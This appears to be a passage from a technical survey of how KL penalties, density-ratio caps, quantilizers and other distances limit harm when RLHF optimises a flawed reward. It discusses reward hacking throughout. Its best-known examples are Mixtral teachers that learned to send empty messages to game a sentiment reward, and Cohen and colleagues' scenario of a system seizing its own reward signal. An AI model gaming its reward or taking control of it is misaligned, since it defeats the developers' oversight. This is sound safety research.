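For instance, under a cap of 10, the mean of an exponentially distributed cost can rise from 1 to at most 1 + log 10 ≈ 3.3, while the M-fold bound is 10. In the running example, the exact maximum and the M-fold bound are both 8.05% under a cap of 8.05.

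Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, steer an image generator to minimise a mixture of mean cost and CVaR, with a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. Here the CVaR describes the steered model's own outputs. By the argument above, a low CVaR also protects against later changes, because it bounds the mean cost of any further policy whose density ratio to the steered model is at most 1/q.

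A developer can impose a cap after training by rejection sampling, as Prinster and colleagues do to regulate an optimised policy. In a simple version, the system draws a response from the fine-tuned policy, accepts it with probability min(1, M/w), and otherwise draws again. Rejecting some responses makes the others more likely, so the final density ratio can exceed M. If the fine-tuned policy gives 63% harm in the running example, a threshold of M = 8.05 reduces harm only to 18%. Reducing it to 8.05% takes a threshold of about 3.2.

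### Quantilizers

In a 2015 paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a decision rule with this kind of guarantee. It ranks the possible actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. For a language model, the base distribution is π_ref and the ranking comes from the proxy reward.

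The guarantee takes one line to prove. The density ratio is 1/q on the responses in the top fraction and zero on all others, so any non-negative cost satisfies

R(π) ≤ R(π_ref)/q.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that sampling from the top 10% can multiply the expected cost by at most 10, and sampling from the top 1% by at most 100. The bound holds no matter how wrong the proxy is. With the reversed reward of the running example and q = 1/8.05, the quantilizer gives exactly 8.05% harm, because ranking by cost produces the CVaR worst case.

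Taylor also proved that the rule is optimal in two respects, and the LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* restates both results. First, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward among policies whose density ratio is at most 1/q, by the same argument as for CVaR but with reward in place of cost. Second, if we know only the hidden cost's average under the reference model, k, then no policy with largest density ratio M can guarantee an expected cost below Mk, because the entire cost might fall on the response with that ratio. The second result assumes that costs can be arbitrarily large. If costs are at most 1, a response that the reference model gives one time in a million can contribute at most a millionth to the reference model's average cost.

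We can use the guarantee to choose q. Suppose the proxy reward is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 under the reference model, and the hidden cost averages 0.1 in the same units. When we sample from the top fraction q, the average hidden cost is at most 0.1/q. The proxy gain minus this worst-case cost is about 0.60 at q = 0.5, peaks at 0.90 near q = 0.19, and falls to −7.3 at q = 0.01.

A quantilizer depends heavily on its base distribution, as MIRI acknowledges, and its guarantee requires that the cost is never negative. The LessWrong post considers hidden effects that can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. A quantilizer then has no guarantee for any q below 1, since it may discard a rare response with a very large hidden benefit, so only exact imitation of the base distribution is safe.

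Repeated choices weaken the protection too. If a system quantilizes ten successive steps with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times more likely. The total cost still rises at most tenfold if each step's cost is independent of the other steps, but this tenfold limit doesn't apply to a harm that requires the whole sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, in which each action affects the next state, and gives an algorithm that computes the policy in polynomial time. It assumes that costs are independent.

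### Wasserstein distance

All the distances so far treat two different responses as simply different, even if one is a light rewording of the other. Wasserstein distance requires a distance d(y, y′) between responses. It is the smallest average distance over which probability must move to turn one policy's distribution into the other's. If similar responses have similar costs, in the sense that

|c(y) − c(y′)| ≤ L·d(y, y′) for every pair,

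then

risk gap ≤ L·W(π, π_ref).

The proof pairs each response from π with one from π_ref, using any plan that moves the probability from one policy to the other. The risk gap is the average difference in cost within pairs, which is at most L times the average distance within pairs. The plan with the smallest average distance gives the bound, because that average is the Wasserstein distance. For any two policies, the bound is exact for some cost function with the same L. If all distinct responses are at distance 1 from each other, Wasserstein distance reduces to total variation.

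For text, the assumption about cost is hard to justify. Changing one digit of a medical dose may turn a correct answer into a fatal one while leaving almost every word the same. Unless the two versions are far apart under d, L must be very large.

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses an approximation to this distance as the penalty in RLHF, because KL compares the probabilities of identical tokens (the word fragments that models generate) and ignores similarity in meaning. In the paper's experiments, this penalty led to better generation than KL or related divergences. This is evidence that the penalty is useful in training, but a bound on harm would still require showing that tokens close in meaning lead to responses with similar costs.

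### One policy measured in several ways

The earlier example shows how much the choice of distance matters. Its policy raises the share of lists among harmless responses from 50% to 90% and leaves harm at 1%. For the Wasserstein bound, we can set the distance between lists and prose to 0.05 and the distance from each to the harmful response to 1, so that L = 1.

| Measure | Value | Harm that the bound permits |
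|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.396 | 40.6% |
| KL | 0.364 nats | about 18% |
| χ² | 0.634 | 8.9% |
| Rényi, order 4 | 0.550 | 4.8% |
| Wasserstein | 0.0198 | 3.0% |
| Largest density ratio | 1.8 | 1.8% |

The density-ratio cap gives the tightest bound here because the policy made a large but even change to common responses. The order reverses if fine-tuning raises one response's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand and keeps the relative probabilities of the others the same. The bound on harm is then 1.1% using total variation and about 3.0% using KL. χ² is about 1,000 and the largest density ratio is a million, so neither gives a useful bound.

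The bounds for best-of-100 sampling also differ by measure. Its KL is at most 3.62 nats, while its χ² is at most 49.3 by Mroueh's formula (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Its density ratio is at most 100, because a response can be returned only if it appears among the 100 draws. The corresponding cap of n for best-of-n is informative when n is small, for any reward model. With the reversed reward, best-of-4 gives 3.9% harm, just below the limit of 4%.

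### Forward and reverse KL

In work on fine-tuning, KL(π‖π_ref) is usually called reverse KL, and KL(π_ref‖π) is called forward KL. Reverse KL averages the log ratio over the new policy's responses, so it is sensitive to responses the policy has added. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it is sensitive to responses the policy has dropped. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the two names the other way round.

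| Probability of the harmful response | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.036 |
| 8.05% | 0.100 | 0.052 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

A forward penalty therefore resists eliminating the harm and does less to prevent its growth. A budget of 0.1 nats permits 12.8% harm under forward KL and 8.05% under reverse KL. Forward KL even permits a harm that the reference model never produces, with probability up to 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. Pinsker's inequality still limits the rise in expected cost if costs are bounded, but forward KL gives no guarantee if they are unbounded. Reverse KL is better for preventing rare or new harms, while forward KL is better for preserving abilities and styles that the reference model already has.

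### Lost improvement and the difficulty of measurement

Any limit on distance also restricts beneficial changes, but some measures restrict them more than others. Eliminating the 1% harm in the running example raises the density ratio on the harmless response to only 1.0101. If the reward is wrong, a cap at that value lets harm rise to at most 1.0101%. Budgets just large enough for the same improvement permit 2% harm under total variation or χ², and 2.7% under KL. But the cap severely restricts rare benefits. With M = 10, a model that finds a correct proof 1% of the time can't improve beyond 10%.

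A Gaussian reward shows the differences for ordinary gains. Each policy below raises the mean reward by 2.51 standard deviations.

| Policy | KL (nats) | χ² | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact RLHF optimum | 3.14 | about 540 | unlimited |
| Best-of-100 | 3.62 | 49.3 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, q ≈ 1.6% | 4.15 | 62.5 | 63.5 |

At the same gain, the RLHF optimum has the smallest KL divergence because its objective penalises KL, but its χ² is about eleven times that of best-of-100. The quantilizer has the smallest maximum density ratio. A bounded proxy reward makes the RLHF optimum's maximum density ratio finite. If the reward scores span a range B, the ratio is at most exp(B/β), which is about 7.4 when B/β = 2 and about 22,000 when B/β = 10.

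KL is much easier to estimate than χ². A developer samples responses from the fine-tuned policy, computes each one's log-probability under both models, and averages the difference. For the RLHF optimum in the table, the log ratio has a mean of 3.14 and a standard deviation of 2.51, so about 64 responses give a standard error of 10% of the mean. Estimating χ² means averaging w, and a few responses with very large ratios dominate that average, so the same relative precision would take about 54,000 responses.

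To estimate the best trade-off from reference samples, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also need the optimum's KL, which they obtain from

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[r]/β − log Z.

Their method estimates Z by averaging exp(r/β), and estimates E_π[r] by weighting the sampled rewards with the same exponentials. They prove that the estimates converge and report fast convergence in their experiments. But the relative variance of a single term in the average for Z equals the optimal policy's χ² divergence from the reference model, so the estimates may again need tens of thousands of samples when that policy is far from the reference model.

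The largest density ratio is even harder to estimate from a sample. The response with the highest ratio may never appear, so the largest value observed is only a lower bound. A developer who wants to rely on a cap for this ratio therefore has to build it into the way the system chooses responses, as best-of-n and quantilizers do.

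## When a small KL divergence permits a large change

A small KL divergence can mislead in two situations. If a score has heavy tails, a policy can raise the average score without limit while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. And if the reference model only approximates the people it imitates, a policy can stay close to the model and still do things those people would never do.

### Heavy tails

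Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the result about heavy tails. Let S be the proxy reward of a response drawn from the reference model. S is heavy-tailed if

e^(at)·P(S > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every a > 0.

A score is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A Pareto score with P(S > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1 is heavy-tailed, while Gaussian and exponential scores are light-tailed. Heavy-tailed scores fail the moment condition behind the KL bound, so the bound is infinite. The theorem shows that a policy can in fact raise the mean score without limit, however small the KL divergence allowed. For any heavy-tailed S with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from S below ε.

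To prove it, shift the scores so that their mean is zero, and pick a constant c > 0 and a threshold t > c. Write q for P(S > t). The new distribution gives scores above t a total probability of c/t and rescales both sides of the threshold evenly. Its mean is higher by

(c/t − q)·(E[S | S > t] − E[S | S ≤ t]).

The second bracket exceeds t, because the average above the threshold is more than t and the average below it is negative. Once t is large enough that c/t > q, the mean therefore rises by at least c − tq. Since S has a finite mean, tq goes to zero, which leaves a rise of at least c in the limit. The KL divergence is

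(c/t)·log[(c/t)/q] + (1 − c/t)·log[(1 − c/t)/(1 − q)].

The second term goes to zero as t grows. The first is at most (c/t)·log(1/q). For any a > 0, a heavy tail has q > e^(−at) once t is large enough, so the first term is eventually below ca. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL divergence goes to zero. Choosing c above M completes the proof.

The earlier Pareto score has a mean of 2, and scores above a threshold t average 2t. Raising the probability of scores above 10,000 from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ produces a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats and adds about 20 to the mean. With a higher threshold, the same increase in the mean requires a smaller divergence.

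| Threshold | Reference probability above it | New probability | KL (nats) | Rise in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 0.0105 | 20 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 | 20 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.000002 | 20 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000003 | 200 |

Raising the mean score by 20 takes a KL divergence of at least 17 nats if the score is exponential with mean 1, and at least 200 nats if it is Gaussian with variance 1. Some other distances are large even when the KL divergence is small. In the first row of the table, the largest density ratio is 100,000 and the Rényi divergence of order 3 is about 8.1. Capping the density ratio at 100 would keep the mean at or below 20.

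The theorem is about distributions of scores, but a policy generates text. Kwa and colleagues apply it to policies by multiplying the reference policy's probability of each response by a factor that depends only on the response's score. The KL between the new policy and the reference policy then equals the KL between their score distributions, and the new response probabilities determine the probability of each next token. This works because ordinary RLHF scores only the finished text and because appending a given token to a text always produces the same longer text.

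### What happens to the true reward

Suppose the true reward r is light-tailed and the proxy's heavy tail comes from the reward model's error e. As the KL goes to zero, the average true reward can't rise above the reference model's level, even though the average proxy reward can go to infinity. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

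The theorem establishes only that training may achieve nothing, although the name suggests disaster. In the first row of the table, the policy has moved 0.001 of its probability, so for any cost between 0 and 1 the risk gap is at most 0.001. The harm can grow without limit only if the true cost is heavy-tailed, as financial losses often are. The theorem then applies to the cost directly, and no KL budget, however small, limits the risk.

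The paper also proves that if the true reward r and the error e are independent and light-tailed, and r has no upper limit, then the true reward of the RLHF optimum grows without limit as β falls to zero. (The printed theorem omits independence, but the result needs it, according to the paper's discussion.) The optimum multiplies reference probabilities by exp((r + e)/β) = exp(r/β)·exp(e/β). Because r and e are independent, the error's factor doesn't affect the distribution of r, so the true reward rises exactly as it would under a perfect reward model with the same β. The error only increases the KL. If r and e are Gaussian with equal variances, the policy gets 71% of the gain that a perfect reward model would give for the same KL.

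Independence does a lot of work here, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. Their counterexample has a standard Gaussian true reward. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when r lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet nearly all responses with a very high proxy score have r between −1 and 1, because a large error is the easiest way to get such a score. The average true reward among them approaches 1 as the proxy score increases, instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but responses with r near 1 need the least error and come to dominate.)

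The problem extends beyond KL. Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among responses whose proxy reward exceeds some threshold. Suppose the true reward is standard Gaussian and the error is independent of it. If the error is also standard Gaussian, responses with a proxy reward above 100 have an average true reward of about 50. If the error has the Pareto distribution, the average is about 0.02, because almost every proxy reward that high results from an extreme error. A quantilizer still limits hidden costs in this case, but it brings almost no benefit.

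Best-of-n sampling is affected too. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the highest of N scores with Gaussian tails grows only like √(2·log N) standard deviations, whereas the highest of N Pareto scores grows like √N. As N increases from 100 to 10,000, the expected maximum rises from about 2.5 to 3.9 for a standard Gaussian, and from about 18 to 177 for the Pareto score.

With a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalised objective has no maximum for any β, because some policy can reach any value, however large. The outcome then depends on the training algorithm. Kwa and colleagues expect that the proxy reward and the KL would more likely both grow, which may allow the true reward to improve. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL at a fixed target. Exploiting reward errors more severely adds almost no KL, while improving real quality uses up the KL allowed, so the policy may give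 up quality. But the algorithm has to come across the extreme responses before it can favour them. In the Pareto example, a developer would need to draw about 100 million responses from the reference model to see one score above 10,000.

### Evidence from reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens each and 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a Gaussian, but it was unclear from the plots whether the tail was heavy in the technical sense. The results on Llama's texts are the better guide, since a reference model generates sentences rather than random tokens.

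Even a sample of 16,000 texts will almost certainly miss a response that appears once in a billion, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which chooses tokens to replace based on a model's gradients. The best sequence scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, with almost no gain in reward. (The paper gives the gain as 0.02571, but the factors it lists multiply to about 0.019. The printed figure would be right if Llama's average reward were −0.3329 instead of 0.3329.) With the same KL divergence, a policy could draw all its responses from the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 of Llama's. The search still covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

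Later work mostly agrees that ordinary reward scores look light-tailed. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models them with Gaussian components and reports evidence that this is reasonable. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that common open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on prompts similar to their training prompts.

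Tails are hard to measure, though. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated the tail index of toxicity scores. This index is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential-type tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. Four chat models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier gave every completion a toxicity probability. On the probability scale the index was between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Three of the four fits also failed a goodness-of-fit test. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the index was between −0.18 and 0, and the fits passed. Sample size also mattered. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Zhou studied toxicity scores rather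 than rewards, but points out that Kwa and colleagues fitted no explicit tail model and did not check whether such a fit would be stable.

"Heavy tail" also has more than one meaning in this literature. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and use "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score near the maximum. Their method estimates the tail separately for each prompt. This is also sensible when the term refers to extreme scores, because a histogram pooled over prompts can hide one prompt with such scores.

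Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the tails of a proxy reward heavy by raising it to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the transformed reward and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The transformation does not change the ranking of responses, so a heavy tail can come entirely from the scale on which training adds up the scores. Under a KL penalty, the stand-in reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model, whereas under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off. The same difference appeared when the policy learned to exploit flaws in a reward model.

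The experiment supports the mechanism, but it doesn't separate the effect of the kind of penalty from the effect of its strength. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, so the higher orders also penalised the same policy more. Their theory gives firmer support. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget of any order above 1 limits the rise in the average reward if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some θ > 0, up to scale. This includes heavy tails with θ below 1. The Pareto tail is heavier still, but Hölder's inequality gives a finite bound for it at orders above 2.

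### Bounded and clipped rewards

A reward model that reads a limited number of tokens can produce only finitely many scores, so its scores can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this but say that scores can still behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Whether a small KL divergence still permits a large change depends on the maximum possible score. If we clip the Pareto score at one million, the policy in the first row of the table still raises the mean by 19.9. If we clip it at 100, no policy within 0.0105 nats can raise the mean by more than about 0.52, although the clipping affects only one reference response in 10,000.

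Clipping is therefore a strong reply when developers can do without the information it discards. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) provides some experimental support. It tested a method that adds reward scores to a model's choice of each next token. When the reward had a large weight and no upper limit, average reward rose, but the share of comparisons that the answers won or tied, as judged by GPT-4, fell below 40%. A tight cap on the reward per token prevented this. Kwa and colleagues give a trading system as an example where the discarded information matters, because the system would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward left them out.

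Light-tailed scores may be weak evidence of light-tailed errors when a reward model is scoring harm. Kwa and colleagues regard them as strong evidence, since heavy tails in the true reward and in the error would have to cancel, which they call unusual. But a reward model may give a moderate score to an extremely harmful response simply because it misses the problem. The scores then stay light-tailed while the error is as heavy-tailed as the harm. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* expects both error and utility to be extremely heavy-tailed, and concludes that we can predict almost nothing without independence. That seems too pessimistic for bounded harm, where the KL bounds hold regardless, but there is little theory for unbounded harm. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves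 guarantees for imperfect reward models under light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### Imitating a trusted agent

Developers usually make a reference model by training it to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even if those people are careful, a policy close to the model may not be close to them.

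The trusted policy π_tr is the behaviour of the people the model imitates. Learning to predict their text makes KL(π_tr‖π_ref) small, and fine-tuning keeps KL(π‖π_ref) small, but neither limits KL(π‖π_tr), because KL has no triangle inequality. If the trusted people in the running example never give the harmful response and the reference model gives it 1% of the time, KL(π_tr‖π_ref) is only 0.01 nats. A fine-tuned policy π with a budget of 0.1 nats can then give the harmful response 8.05% of the time, and KL(π‖π_tr) is infinite.

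A model that predicts well should keep that 1%. In an unfamiliar situation it can't determine what the person would do, so it has to give some probability to actions that the person would in fact never take. Reinforcement learning can then select those actions and make them common.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction. It mixes the predictions of all computable models, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates by Bayes' rule on a history that begins with the trusted people's actions. Suppose that an event E then happens for the first time. For every model in the mixture there is another that agrees with it until E happens, and then switches to a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. Past data can't separate the two models, since E had never happened. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which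 covers the description of the event, the reward function and the search for a plan. The imitator therefore gives the plan at least 2^(−Δ) of its weight. A policy that follows the plan after E has a KL divergence of at most Δ·log 2 nats from the imitator over its whole remaining lifetime. (The printed theorem has the looser Δ/log 2.)

If Δ were 1,000 bits, the total would be 693 nats, or about 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions. More training data hardly helps, because the bound depends on the amount of data only through the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen, which grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

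The theorem makes no assumption about how safe the trusted people are, but it supports a warning only if several further premises hold. Getting nearly maximal reward has to be dangerous, as it might be if a system could do so only by taking control of its own reward signal. The system must be capable enough to find a way to get that reward, and a simple new event must occur. Real language models would also have to resemble Solomonoff induction in seldom ruling out simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues concede that no practical system runs this algorithm. They also argue that total variation would be a worse constraint than KL. Under a total variation constraint, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference model is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

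Their experiment tests part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The fine-tuned policy plays a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral plays the student. The teacher's reward depends on how positive a sentiment classifier rates each of the student's replies. Each conversation lasts 256 tokens, and the teacher has a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

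The teachers learned to send empty messages, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and the teacher's silence leaves room for many replies. With 20 nats, the policy used much of its KL budget at the start to establish the silence, and continuing it then used very little. With 10 nats, it used nearly all of its budget on the same change and only partly succeeded. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the unmodified teacher over the 20-nat policy in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat policy in 84.7%. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations and kept the total budget fixed, empty messages stayed as frequent under 10 nats and became more frequent under 20, although the KL per token had fallen. A low KL per token therefore does not rule out a large change in behaviour in long conversations.

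It is less clear how much the experiment tells us about imitation. Cohen and colleagues reason that 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain, and that fewer than one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. They conclude that the policy must be further from real people than from Mixtral. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a guess about the training data, not a measurement. Much of the result follows from the size of the budget alone. They also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because it earned much less reward than the others.

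### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL constraint but changing the reference model. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis about the trusted people that remains plausible on the evidence. Suppose three plausible hypotheses put the harmful response at 0%, 1% and 3%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weights them equally would give it about 1.3%, while the pessimistic one gives it 0%. The pessimistic imitator gives the harmless response 97%, the lowest of its three probabilities, and uses the remaining 3% to ask a person for help.

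If the true description of the trusted people is among the plausible hypotheses, this imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. The log ratio to the imitator is then at least as large as the log ratio to the trusted policy, so

KL(π‖π_tr) ≤ KL(π‖pessimistic imitator).

A limit on the KL divergence from the imitator therefore also limits the divergence from the people it imitates. The true description stays among the plausible hypotheses with probability at least 1 − δ, provided it was in the model class initially and the plausibility threshold is low enough. Requests for help become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for language. Cohen and colleagues mention approximating it with an ensemble of models, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless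 there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers the relevant hypotheses.

### The reference model's own risk

The risk of a fine-tuned policy relative to the trusted people splits into two parts:

R(π) − R(π_tr) = [R(π) − R(π_ref)] + [R(π_ref) − R(π_tr)].

A KL penalty can limit the first bracket, which is the risk gap, but not the second, which doesn't involve the fine-tuned policy. If the reference model gives harmful responses 20% of the time, a policy with zero KL divergence from it does too, so its risk gap is zero.

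For costs between 0 and 1, the missing triangle inequality is less serious than the infinite KL in the example suggests. Total variation does obey a triangle inequality, and Pinsker's inequality holds for KL in either order, so

R(π) − R(π_tr) ≤ √(KL(π‖π_ref)/2) + √(KL(π_tr‖π_ref)/2).

For divergences of 0.1 and 0.01 nats, the bound is about 0.29, while the true difference is 0.08. The bound is useless once either divergence reaches 2 nats, which can easily happen over a whole conversation. Both budgets in the Mixtral experiment were far above 2 nats.

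Developers also can't calculate KL(π_tr‖π_ref) from the training loss. The average loss on human text is this divergence plus the entropy of the text, which reflects how unpredictable people's writing is, and nobody knows that entropy exactly. Developers have to test the reference model itself to learn how risky it is.

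## The KL penalty as protection against a wrong reward

The bounds so far limit the harm a policy can do when the cost function is given. During training, developers can compute the proxy reward of any response, but not its true reward. As before, e = r̂ − r is the amount by which the reward model overrates a response. Convex duality shows that a KL penalty accounts for e, so several authors describe regularised policies as robust to a wrong reward. There is a real guarantee behind this description, but its strength depends on the size of the reward model's errors, which the penalty does not reduce.

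### The penalty as a worst case

Take one prompt, and let Δ(y) be any bounded change to the reward. Setting f = Δ/β in the Donsker-Varadhan formula and multiplying by β gives

β·KL(π‖π_ref) = sup over Δ of { E_π[Δ] − β·log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] }.

Subtracting both sides from E_π[r̂] turns the least upper bound into a greatest lower bound ("inf"):

E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = inf over Δ of { E_π[r̂ − Δ] + β·log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] }.

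The left side is the RLHF objective. On the right side, an imaginary adversary lowers the reward of each response by Δ, or raises it where Δ is negative. A second term counts against the adversary and depends on how large the reductions are under the reference model. The worst-case choice is Δ = β·log(π/π_ref). The second term is then zero, because the density ratio π/π_ref averages to 1 under the reference model, so only the KL penalty is subtracted from the expected reward.

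At β = 0.463, the reversed reward model produces the earlier policy with 8.05% harm. The proxy gives the harmful response a score of 1 and the harmless one 0. The worst Δ lowers the harmful response's score by 0.97 and raises the harmless one's by 0.03, so both end up at about 0.034. The penalised objective, 0.0805 − 0.463·0.1, has the same value.

### A lower bound on the true reward

The infimum is at most the value for any particular Δ. Choosing Δ = e makes r̂ − Δ the true reward, and rearranging gives

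E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − β·log E_ref[exp(e/β)].

A developer can measure the first two terms on the right, which are the new policy's proxy score and the KL penalty. The last term measures how much the reward model overrates the reference model's own responses. It is close to the average error when β is large, and it approaches the largest error on any response the reference model can give as β shrinks. Only overestimates can make this term large. With many prompts, the inequality holds when each term is averaged over the prompts.

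For a fixed β, the policy that maximises this lower bound is the RLHF optimum, because the last term doesn't involve π. This is the best theoretical argument for the KL penalty. Ordinary training maximises a guaranteed level of true reward, even if we don't know where the reward model is wrong.

Developers usually care about improvement over the reference model. Subtracting E_ref[r] from both sides gives

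true gain ≥ proxy gain − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − β·ψ_e(1/β), where ψ_e(t) = log E_ref[exp(t·(e − E_ref[e]))].

The average error no longer appears in the bound. The inequality holds for every β > 0, so we can choose the β that makes it tightest, even if it differs from the training coefficient.

Suppose the error is Gaussian under the reference model, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Then β·ψ_e(1/β) = s²/(2β), and the total deduction is β·KL + s²/(2β). It is smallest at β = s/√(2·KL), where it equals

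s·√(2·KL).

This is the earlier sub-Gaussian bound with the reward error in place of the cost. With s = 0.5 and a KL of 8 nats, the true gain falls short of the proxy gain by at most 2.

If the proxy is also Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, the RLHF optimum has a proxy gain of σ·√(2·KL), so its true gain is at least (σ − s)·√(2·KL). With σ = 1 and s = 0.5, training at β = 0.25 reaches a KL of 8 nats and a proxy gain of 4, so the true gain is at least 2. The inequality gives this bound, its tightest, when its β is set to 0.125. Using the training value of 0.25 there instead would give a deduction of 2.5 and guarantee a true gain of only 1.5.

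The true gain equals the bound of 2 if the error is half the proxy score, since the true reward is then the other half. If the error is independent of the true reward, the true gain is 3. The true reward doesn't peak and then decline in either case, so the Gaussian model can't by itself explain overoptimisation.

The Gaussian formula can greatly understate the possible loss when errors are rare and large. Suppose the reward model is exact except on one reference response in 10,000, which it overrates by 5 points. The error's standard deviation is only 0.05, so the formula would allow a loss of at most 0.2 at a KL of 8 nats. But a policy with that KL can give the overrated response about 90% of the time, for a loss of 4.5. A sample of 1,000 reference responses would miss the flaw about nine times in ten. For heavy-tailed overestimates, the last term is infinite for every β, so the bound gives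 no guarantee.

### How proxy gains pass to the true reward

Mroueh has a proposition on the same question that is easy to mistake for the lower bound above, although it limits the true gain from the other side. Let π be the RLHF optimum for the proxy and π* the optimum for the true reward, at the same β. The best attainable value of the penalised objective is β·log Z, with Z computed from the relevant reward. Since π attains this value for the proxy, but cannot exceed it for the true reward,

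E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z(r̂) and E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ β·log Z(r).

The KL terms cancel when we subtract. The ratio Z(r̂)/Z(r) is the average of exp(e/β) under π*, so

true gain ≤ proxy gain − β·log E_π*[exp((e − E_ref[e])/β)].

The errors that matter here are those on responses an ideally trained policy would give. In the independent Gaussian example, the true gain is 3, while this inequality gives an upper bound of 3.5 and the other gives a lower bound of 2.

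To explain overoptimisation, Mroueh adds the assumption that the deducted term is at least δ·KL(π*‖π_ref) for some δ > 0. This means that overestimation grows in proportion to distance from the reference model. For a sub-Gaussian proxy the result is

true gain ≤ √(2σ²·KL(π‖π_ref)) − δ·KL(π*‖π_ref).

If the two divergences are equal, with σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, this ceiling rises to 1 at 2 nats and returns to zero at 8. Experiments with reward models have found a similar rise and fall, but here the fall comes from the added assumption. For independent Gaussian errors, the largest δ that satisfies this assumption shrinks to zero along with β, so no fixed δ satisfies it throughout training.

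For best-of-n sampling, Mroueh assumes that the proxy is within ε of the true reward on every response. The proxy and true gains then differ by at most 2ε times the total variation distance from the reference model. This bound is about 1.89ε for n = 100 and never exceeds 2ε for any n. The assumption is much stronger than requiring a small standard deviation, and the overrated response in the previous example would violate it for any ε below 5.

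### Which rewards the adversary may choose

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a general form of the duality for reinforcement learning, covering any concave objective defined on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. The maximum of the objective equals the minimum an adversary can reach by choosing a replacement reward r′, where the adversary minimises the best achievable reward under r′ plus a convex penalty for the replacement. When the regulariser is entropy, which amounts to a KL penalty towards uniformly random actions, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially as r′ falls below the original reward.

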